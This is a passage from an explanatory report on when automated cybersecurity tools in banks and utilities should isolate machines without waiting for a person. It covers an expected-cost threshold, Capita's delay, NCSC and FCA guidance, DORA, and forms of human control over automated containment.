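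An enforcement case about a missed attack would be harder to bring. Every detector misses some attacks, and no rule sets an acceptable miss rate, so a regulator would have to show that the firm chose, tested or ran its tool carelessly. The best evidence would be the firm's own records. If a bank measured its detection rate every month and ignored a steady fall, the regulator would have a much stronger case than if the bank had never measured it. Legal duties to test are partly a remedy for this, because without them a firm would face less legal risk if it didn't measure its tool's performance.

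### A decision that must be made in seconds

Capita's 58-hour delay is a good argument for letting a tool isolate computers by itself. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), makes the contrary argument in *One does not simply defend agentically*. Chismon argues that an attacker's program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, while a defensive action often produces no such signal and takes place on the live systems it is supposed to protect. A bad firewall rule can cause the same outage as an attack. A person therefore has to weigh each action and answer for it, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026).

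Both arguments apply to a bank hit by ransomware at three in the morning. Suppose the malware encrypts 20 servers a minute and the on-call analyst needs 15 minutes to wake up, log in and decide what to do. The bank would lose 300 servers in that time. With a tool that acted within five seconds, it would lose one or two. But if the alert were false, the tool might shut down healthy servers while the analyst was still asleep.

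Which mistake is worse depends on the machine. Let *p* be the chance that the alert is real, *D* the extra damage from waiting if it is, and *F* the damage from isolating the machine if it isn't. Acting at once has the lower expected cost when:

*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

Rearranging gives the lowest probability at which the tool should act without waiting:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *D*)

The amounts below are invented, but they show how much the answer can vary within one bank.

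| Machine | Cost of isolating it wrongly (*F*) | Extra damage from waiting (*D*) | Act at once if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee's laptop | £500 | £49,500 | 1% |
| File server | £20,000 | £180,000 | 10% |
| Payment server | £2 million | £3 million | 40% |

If a tool's alerts are right 20% of the time, the bank could reasonably let it isolate laptops and file servers automatically, but not payment servers. The bank can do this calculation only if it knows the tool's precision on the bank's network, which is another reason to measure it.

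The formula has two weaknesses. It assumes that the analyst would make the right decision after the wait, but someone who has just woken up may not. It also treats each alert separately, so it understates the harm from a false alarm that isolates every laptop at once. An hourly limit on isolations would reduce that harm.

Chismon's framework for judging when to automate considers an action's reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop suits automation on most of these criteria because it affects one person and an analyst can undo it. Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising threat reports, and warns that agentic defence is not yet ready to rely on. New guidance from the NCSC and its international partners, as summarised by New Business, also advises organisations to start small and use agents only for low-risk tasks.

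People can control automated containment in several ways, but some are too slow for the ransomware case.

| Form of control | Does it work when the tool has only seconds? |
|---|---|
| A person approves each action | No, unless someone is already watching and can judge the alert almost instantly |
| The tool waits a minute for a veto | Only if a minute of further damage is acceptable |
| A person decides in advance which machines the tool may isolate, and how many | Yes |
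| A person reverses the action afterwards | Yes, if the action is reversible and the bank can tolerate the interruption |
| A person can switch off automatic containment | It stops later mistakes, but not the first |
| A person reviews a sample of past actions | It improves later decisions only |

Because of automation bias, an analyst with only 60 seconds to approve an action may also accept the tool's verdict without much thought.

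Whether the bank satisfies the British regulators' practices depends on what "capable of changing outcomes" means. Limits set in advance restrict what the tool can do, and a quick reversal shortens the effect of a mistake, but a log that somebody reads the following week can't change the outcome of that incident. Chismon's principle is harder to satisfy if a person must weigh each action separately, because nobody can do that in five seconds. A named manager could still weigh a class of actions, such as isolating up to 50 laptops, and answer for the results. That seems to be the strictest human control compatible with acting in seconds.

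The FCA's example of human approval for higher-risk actions works for laptops and other routine cases, but it is less helpful for a payment server under attack, where both acting and waiting are high-risk. A bank has to decide beforehand which mistake it would rather make, and it can reduce the harm from either by changing its network. For example, if it had a second payment system on a separate segment, it could isolate the first and keep making payments. DORA encourages such designs by requiring networks that banks can sever or segment instantly, and it mentions automatic isolation as one possible technique.

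A utility may not be able to disconnect a device safely and reconnect it later. If a detector flags a possible takeover of the controller of a chemical dosing pump, disconnecting the controller could stop treatment or leave the pump running at the wrong rate, and reconnecting it ten minutes later would not undo the harm. The tool could instead block remote access to the controller and alert an operator, leaving local control in place. This stops a remote intruder but not malicious code already on the controller, so the operator still needs a way to run the pump by hand.
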